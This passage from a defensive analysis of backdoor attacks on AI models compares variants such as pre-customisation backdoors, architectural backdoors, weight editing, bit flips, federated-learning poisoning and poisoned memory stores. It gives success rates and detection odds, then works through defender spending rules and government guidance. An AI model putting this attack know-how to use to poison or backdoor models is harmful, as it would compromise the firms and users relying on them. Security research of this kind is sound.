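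A customer comparing two downloads might choose the backdoored model if it performs better. On CIFAR-10, one backdoored model reached 91.04% accuracy after customisation, compared with 51.58% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

The attacker's main difficulty is anticipating the victim's task. When the researchers prepared the attack with a different but similar collection of photographs, it worked 97.64% of the time and the model was as accurate as a clean one. When they prepared it with faces labelled by gender, it worked 79.26% of the time, but the customised model classified only 11.50% of ordinary images correctly. Guessing among the ten categories would have scored about 10%, so any customer would have rejected the model.

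The victim must also follow the supplier's advice on how to match the model's old categories to the new ones. These conditions make the attack much less useful to a stranger uploading files for anyone to download than to a supplier who knows its customers. BadBone also covers only image models, and Help Net Security says that researchers have no record of its use in deployed systems. It belongs in the middle group mainly because its code is public and existing scanners perform badly against it.

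### Attacks that ask for too much access

An architectural backdoor survives more than any other variant. The attacker hides it in the definition of the model's structure, in components with no learned weights, so it remains even if the victim retrains the model from scratch. Langford and colleagues describe 12 types and give the example of a driver who wants a private road's cameras to misread his number plate.

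In the same study, developers who looked through model definitions recognised suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. They preferred the backdoored version in 33% of side-by-side comparisons, and coding style influenced their choice more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than people at spotting the problem, so a firm that already uses one to review code could have it read model definitions too.

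The attack requires a victim who takes the model's definition from an unofficial source. Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim who runs the model in isolation and checks for harmful code. Against a less careful victim, the attacker could put ordinary malware in the same download. A more careful victim would use the official definition or compare the two. That leaves a narrow group of victims who isolate a model but don't check where its definition came from.

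Editing weights on a victim's machine makes even less sense for most outsiders. Papailiopoulos needed to change only ten neurons, but, as TechRadar notes, an attacker must be able to modify the weights directly. Someone with that much control over a computer can usually steal its passwords without involving the model. The victim's next model update would erase the edit, and comparing the file's fingerprint with the official one would reveal it. The technique is far more useful before an upload, as another way to make an altered copy.

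An attacker can also change a model while it is running by flipping bits in the computer's memory. In 2020, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues calculated that flipping 84 chosen bits out of 88 million would make an image classifier assign 92% of triggered test images to the attacker's class. Rowhammer, the usual method for flipping bits, is already hard to use against a real victim. The attacker would also need to know where the model is stored in memory and be able to flip the right bits there, and reloading the model from disk would undo the changes.

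### Strangers who train a model together

In federated learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages to make the next version. A malicious device can return changes that contain a backdoor.

Papers on this attack often assume that the attacker takes part in every round and controls 20% to 50% of the devices. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under conditions less favorable to the attacker. They simulated 100 devices that differed in speed, connection quality and data. The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of them, and ten devices were chosen at random each round. The researchers averaged attack success over the last tenth of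 training instead of reporting it for the final round, so a brief success counted for less.

Attacks that had looked strong almost everywhere else became unreliable on tabular data. On hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did poorly however many devices the attacker controlled. On shopping records, an attack called DBA succeeded at one particular share of malicious devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would have noticed. Giving the attacker more devices sometimes made an attack weaker.

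Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles, and the text attacks did little damage to the model's normal performance. The researchers used no special defences, which is realistic, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they list have no stated protection against poisoned model updates.

One of their arguments also makes the attack sound harder than it is. They calculate that, with a tenth of the devices chosen each round, an attack has a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵) of lasting five rounds in a row, and call this almost impossible. But that is the chance of one particular device being chosen all five times. An attacker with ten of the 100 devices would have at least one chosen in about 67% of rounds, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. Their argument is stronger when they consider several malicious devices at once. To have a 99% chance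 of at least four among the ten chosen, the attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

Real systems can involve millions of phones, so an attacker might have to take over tens of thousands to control even 1%. Criminals do run large networks of hijacked devices, but they can use them to steal from the owners directly instead of planting a backdoor. Chen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the success rates reported in earlier papers. Even when the backdoor works, the attacker gains little over a simpler attack.

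### Criminals, states and insiders

Attackers are most likely to use planted memories, poisoned retrieval stores and altered copies of models, followed by poisoned fine-tuning data. This order assumes an outsider who wants money fairly soon. Malicious files and fake downloads still work for such a criminal, so the other variants offer little that would justify the extra trouble.

A state may face a target that has already blocked the simpler attacks, which makes B small. It can also wait for years and cares more about staying hidden. Poisoned pretraining data therefore becomes more likely, as do backdoors that stay dormant until a model is customised, because a state may be able to find out what its target is building. Altered copies remain attractive if the state can get one to a particular contractor, and it could devote the resources needed for constructions designed to resist detection.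 Planted memories become less likely because anyone who opens the memory list can read them. A state that can interfere with a target's equipment before delivery might also reconsider hardware attacks.

An insider already has access that other attackers have to work for. Insiders would probably tamper with fine-tuning data first, because a few bad examples can pass for carelessness, whereas an unexplained edit to the weights is hard to excuse. Even so, direct weight editing moves from near the bottom of the likelihood ranking to near the top for someone whose job includes preparing a model for release. The insider's main worry is being identified, since records of who changed what may lead investigators to one employee, whereas someone who uploads a file under a false name can often disappear.

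Only the ranking for criminals has much support from real behaviour, namely altered templates and planted memories. The other two rankings are inferences from the tests and from what those attackers are likely to want.

The table compares the variants for an outside attacker with ordinary resources, starting with the most likely.

| Variant | Access needed | Cost and skill | Reliability after the victim's changes | Gain over a simpler attack | Chance of being caught |
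|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory or retrieval store | A link, email, web page or shared document | Very low | Fair; can outlast a model update | Good; one success affects later conversations | Moderate; the text is readable, but few people look |
| Altered copy of an open-weight model | An account on a model hub | Low | High if the victim runs it unchanged | Low while altered templates and malicious files work | Low from the weights alone; higher if the victim checks the source |
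| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way into data the firm collects | Low to moderate | High; little later training | Moderate for someone with no other way in | Moderate; the firm can search its data |
| Poisoned web pretraining data | Pages that developers collect | Low to plant, hard to test | Uncertain after safety training | Low for quick money, high for lasting influence | Low |
| Backdoor awaiting customisation | Supplying the model and knowing the task | Moderate | High if the attacker anticipates the task | Low for most outsiders | Low with the scanners tested |
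| Architectural backdoor | A victim who uses the attacker's model definition | Moderate to high | Very high; survives full retraining | Low; malware could use the same download | Moderate; rises if a language model reviews it |
| Federated learning backdoor | Control of many participating devices | High | Unstable | Low; the devices are worth robbing directly | Moderate; accuracy may fall |
| Weight editing on the victim's device | Permission to change the victim's files | Low once inside | Lost at the next model update | Very low | High if the victim compares fingerprints |
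| Hardware bit flips | A program on the same vulnerable hardware | Very high | Lost when the model reloads | Very low | Low while the model is running |

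## How much to spend now, and which signs should change it

A defender who knows which backdoors are likeliest still has to decide how much to spend on them. A simple rule is to pay for a measure if

p × L × s > C.

Here p is the probability that the attack hits the defender in a given year, L is the resulting loss, s is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's yearly cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs $200,000 a year and would halve a $20 million loss. It would save $10 million each time the attack happened, so it pays for itself if the chance of an attack is more than 2% a year, or about once in 50 years.

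Nobody knows p for weight backdoors. But a defender can work out the value of p at which a measure breaks even, then ask whether the real value could plausibly be that high. A firm that could lose only $2 million would need a yearly probability above 20% to justify the same measure, which is hard to believe of an attack with no confirmed victims. With $20 million at stake, a sceptic would still think 2% too high, but people who expect attackers to adapt could reasonably disagree.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

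For ordinary attacks, a firm can get some evidence from its own systems. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions by hand to estimate the highest plausible attack rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions include no attacks, for example, the firm can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all predictions. This helps little with backdoors, because a sample that small would almost certainly miss a backdoor that an attacker used once in ten million predictions.

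A measure that passes the test may not be the best use of the money. If p is 3%, the measure in the example prevents $300,000 of losses a year for $200,000. If the same money would prevent $800,000 of losses from stolen passwords, the firm should deal with stolen passwords first.

The rule also treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to what defenders do. The Gordon-Loeb model (2002), a standard approach to security budgets, includes only the defender's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses a strategy, and concludes that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon-Loeb model implies. Defenders should therefore treat a measure that falls just short of breaking even as a close call.

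### When it pays to wait

Waiting can be the best policy even for a defender who expects attacks. Böhme and Moore (2010) explain why in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In their model, a defender protects something valuable against 25 possible attacks, each with its own countermeasure. The defender knows the cost of each countermeasure but can only estimate which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows which are cheapest, and in each round uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it before the next round.

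In their worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack should cost the attacker about $15,000, and each of the others about $1,000 more than the one before. A defender who can rank the attacks perfectly should block the first 11 and ignore the rest. (If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth attack would cost $26,000 and bring in only $25,000.)

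The answer changes as the defender becomes less sure of the ranking:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences to buy with only one chance | Defences to buy first if more can follow | Rounds with an attack if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can react to attacks buys fewer defences at the start than one who can buy only once. It suffers more attacks, but it learns from them where to spend the rest of its money, and so earns a 52.8% return on its security spending instead of 31.2%. With high uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once does best to buy no defences, while one who can react still buys a few.

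British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks responded with PIN readers for online payments.

Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, so a policy that suits one firm may be bad for its customers. They also found that if defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them before any attack.

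### When the response comes too late

The defender in the model loses $25,000, learns which attack caused the loss, and blocks it. But a firm may already be running an AI model with a backdoor in its weights when the first case becomes public. It can replace the AI model, but it can't take back documents a spy has copied or recover money a thief has spent.

The spending rule can include this. Let h be the share of the preventable loss that would happen before the firm could respond to the first public case. Paying for a measure now, rather than after that case, makes sense only if

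p × L × s × h > C.

In the $200,000 example, if h is 20%, the yearly probability has to exceed 10%, so waiting looks sensible. If h is 80%, the probability only has to exceed 2.5%. Card fraud is closer to the first case because a bank sees the losses quickly and can change its checks, while espionage is closer to the second. For a backdoor that activates on a future date, h could be close to zero if someone discovers it and the firm replaces the model before that date.

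A firm can reduce h by keeping records that let it check, on the day a case becomes public, whether it is affected. Good records make it safer to delay buying a scanner.

### Measures that also stop known attacks

Some measures would be useful even if nobody ever used a weight backdoor. Limiting what an AI agent can do, for example, also protects against prompt injection. Suppose these limits cost a firm $40,000 a year and would prevent 60% of a $1 million loss from either attack. If backdoors were the only danger, the yearly probability of that loss would have to exceed 6.7% for the limits to be worth their cost. But if prompt injection has a 5% yearly chance of causing the loss, the limits already save an average of $30,000 a year. Preventing backdoor losses then has to cover only the other $10,000, which it would do if their yearly probability were above 1.7%.

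Trigger scanning and specialised red-teaming have little or no use beyond defending against backdoors, so the risk from backdoors has to justify nearly all of their cost.

| Measure | Known problems it also helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original releases from trusted sources | Fake models and altered templates | A backdoor in the original release |
| Signatures and hashes | Files that someone changed after publication | Anything planted before the signature or hash |
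| File formats that can't run code | Malware that runs when a model loads | Weight backdoors and instructions in templates |
| Records of data and model versions | Accidental corruption and ordinary tampering | Poison that was in the data when it arrived |
| Limited agent permissions | Prompt injection and agents' own mistakes | Bad advice, insecure code and misuse of allowed actions |
| Trigger scanning | Very little | Triggers or behaviour that the scanner can't recognise |
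| Specialised red-teaming | Some weaknesses in data handling and monitoring | Backdoors unlike those the testers planted |

A valid signature proves where a model came from, but not that it behaves well. A hash proves even less if it is published on the same page as the file, since an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

Limited permissions are probably the best value for a firm that uses agents, because they work even if no one knows whether a bad instruction came from a web page, a template or a backdoor. An agent that can't read stored passwords can't send them to a stranger. But an agent that has to write code can still write a subtle security flaw, so someone has to review the code as well.

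### What governments advise

In March 2026, cyber agencies from eight countries published revised guidance on the AI supply chain. The version from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends most of the general measures in the table, along with a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. The agencies say that file formats that hold only weights rarely have significant downsides. The additions in the revision, listed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), include keeping outside data on isolated machines until someone has tested it.

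The agencies also suggest considering tools that scan models, but warn that it can be hard to verify how well they work. They leave each organisation to set its own priorities. A firm that adopted the general measures and put off buying a trigger scanner could reasonably say it had followed this advice.

Some of the agencies' advice is weaker against backdoors than it sounds. They recommend regular performance tests, partly because unexpected results can indicate poisoning, but a good result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. They also suggest fine-tuning or compressing a model to disrupt tampering. That may help against malware hidden in the weights, but backdoors have survived both retraining on new traffic signs and Anthropic's safety training.

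*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and others, goes further on records. It is meant mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends a signed log of data changes that people can add to but not alter, with each change signed by whoever made it. The organisation should also check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. A small firm could get much of the benefit from dated copies of its data and a list of who changed what.

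A firm shouldn't count on the NSA's suggestion to dilute a small amount of poison with clean training data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results from later that year suggest that dilution offers little protection.

The NSA also wants model developers to certify that their training data included nothing known to be compromised. An honest developer could certify this for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The agency acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor".

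The guidance is weak evidence that backdoor attacks have begun, so it is a poor reason to raise an estimate of p for weight backdoors. NCSC-NZ states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names no case. It cites joint reporting on AI data security for the first claim, apparently the NSA document. The poisoning costs in that document come from 2023 research, not incidents. Poisoned data also needn't contain a trigger, so evidence of poisoning isn't necessarily evidence of backdoors.

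### What each defender should buy

A firm that uses a model through an API can't scan the weights, so it should spend most of its money on limiting what the model can do and monitoring what it does. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any, and a person can approve payments that an agent prepares. NCSC-NZ also recommends contracts that require suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them and that give customers the right to audit. A small customer is unlikely to get audit rights from a frontier lab, but it can choose a supplier that publishes how it protects its training.

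A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model should start with the original developer's release, record its hash and add it to a registry. It should also test outside data before using it and protect the examples it uses to check the model's performance, because the check is worthless if an attacker has altered those examples too.

Whether this firm should also scan for triggers depends on what it could lose. Microsoft's scanner runs the model without training it further, so the main expense is likely to be paying staff to investigate alarms. Suppose scanning costs $50,000 a year and would prevent 40% of a $5 million loss. Scanning is then worth its cost only if the yearly probability of that loss is above 2.5%, and most firms could reasonably decline. A bank with $100 million at stake would break even at 0.125%, so it has a much better case for at least a trial.

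A frontier laboratory should do all of this and employ some specialists. If they prevented a fifth of the $2 million expected yearly loss in the earlier example, their work would be worth $400,000 a year, which might pay for one or two people. If the attack were ten times as likely, the same work would be worth $4 million a year. The laboratory may therefore want to start with a small team that it can expand if the evidence changes.

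### Signs that should change the budget

A security team that decides in advance what evidence would change its plans is less likely to overreact to a headline or ignore a real warning. These thresholds are judgements, and a firm with more at stake should act on weaker evidence.

| Sign | Who would probably see it first | What would be convincing | What it should unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recovered trigger with evidence of intent | A model hub, or investigators tracing a loss | A second team reproduces the behaviour from the weights, and messages or other files show its purpose | An immediate search for that model, then scanning of third-party models |
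| Ready-made tools or sales on criminal markets | Police and companies that monitor those markets | Investigators find a purchased backdoor on a victim's system | A scanner trial at firms that use altered models |
| Repeated uploads with tampered weights | Model hubs | Several unconnected accounts upload models with working backdoors | Stricter hygiene for everyone, and regular scanning for firms that need altered copies |
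| A state operation | The target or an intelligence agency | Published technical evidence that outside experts can check | Dedicated staff at laboratories, government suppliers and similar targets |
| Old routes closing | Model hubs and incident investigators | Fewer malicious files and templates reach users, though attackers keep trying | Closer attention to the research, and a scanner trial |

A recovered trigger is the strongest of these signs, but it may turn out to be a developer's fingerprint or a research sample. Even a real attack may affect only one model. A firm that doesn't run that model or anything built on it has time to find out how the attack worked before buying a scanner that might not detect it.

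Criminal advertisements are much weaker evidence, because sellers exaggerate and sometimes cheat their customers. Free tools for planting backdoors already exist, so a new one would mean little. Repeat customers would be better evidence, since criminals are unlikely to keep paying for something that makes them no money.

Upload counts can overstate the threat, because one person can open 20 accounts and a researcher testing a hub's defences may look like a criminal. They can also understate it, because hubs mostly search for harmful code and suspicious templates and could miss tampered weights altogether. The malicious files and templates already found on Hugging Face are a reason to improve basic security now, but they don't meet this threshold.

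Evidence of attacks by states tends to emerge late, as it did with Flame. Governments may also accuse a rival for political reasons or keep their best evidence secret. Even a well-supported accusation would matter far more to a defence contractor than to a hotel chain, whose most likely attackers would still be criminals.

The closing of old attack routes is the hardest sign to interpret. If hubs detect fewer malicious files, attackers may have given up on that route, or they may have found another way past the scanners. Those who gave up may switch to something equally simple, as card thieves did when they moved to foreign cash machines. This sign therefore justifies a trial but not a large permanent budget.

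The firm should redo the calculation before it lets an agent pay invoices or change a product's code, because that access raises L immediately, even if attackers are doing nothing new. It should also redo the calculation if a scanner becomes cheaper or more accurate, because a measure that wasn't worth buying last year may be worth buying now.

### PromptLock, a false alarm

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write scripts that searched a computer, copied selected files and encrypted them.

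ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal and had not seen it in any attack. It said from the start that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. On 3 September it added that researchers who wrote an academic study had contacted it about a very similar prototype. Researchers at New York University confirmed to CyberScoop that they had written the code, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing.

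PromptLock stayed in the record of AI threats after the correction. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes it under the title *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry makes clear that nobody had used the program maliciously, but a count of the monitor's entries would still include it. In December, ESET still gave PromptLock as its example when it wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality".

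A firm could have avoided this mistake by asking whether PromptLock had a victim and who had made it. The same questions apply to a report of a weight backdoor, and the answers can change whether the $50,000 scanner is worth buying. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals have started using weight backdoors, and that its own yearly risk is 10% if they have and practically zero if they haven't. Its overall yearly risk is then 1%, below the 2.5% at which the scanner breaks even.

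Suppose an unverified report is twice as likely to appear once criminals have started. After seeing one, the firm should raise its estimate that they have started from 10% to about 18%. Its own risk is then 1.8%, still too low to justify the scanner. If a report with a confirmed victim and evidence of intent is 30 times as likely once criminals have started, seeing one should raise the estimate from 10% to about 77%. The firm's risk is then 7.7%, and it should buy the scanner. These numbers are invented, but under most reasonable assumptions the second report should raise the estimate much more than the first.

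PromptLock was a proof of concept, but Google's analysts later observed attackers using AI-powered malware, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. ESET then found PromptSpy, an Android program that uses Google's Gemini model and seems to target people in Argentina for financial gain. But ESET had not detected it on its customers' devices and said that it too might be a proof of concept.

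When a report of a weight backdoor appears, a firm can check its registry for the named model and tighten its agents' permissions the same day, at almost no cost. The initial report on PromptLock took a week to correct, so a firm can usually wait for independent confirmation before it buys a scanner or hires anyone, unless it is already running the affected model.
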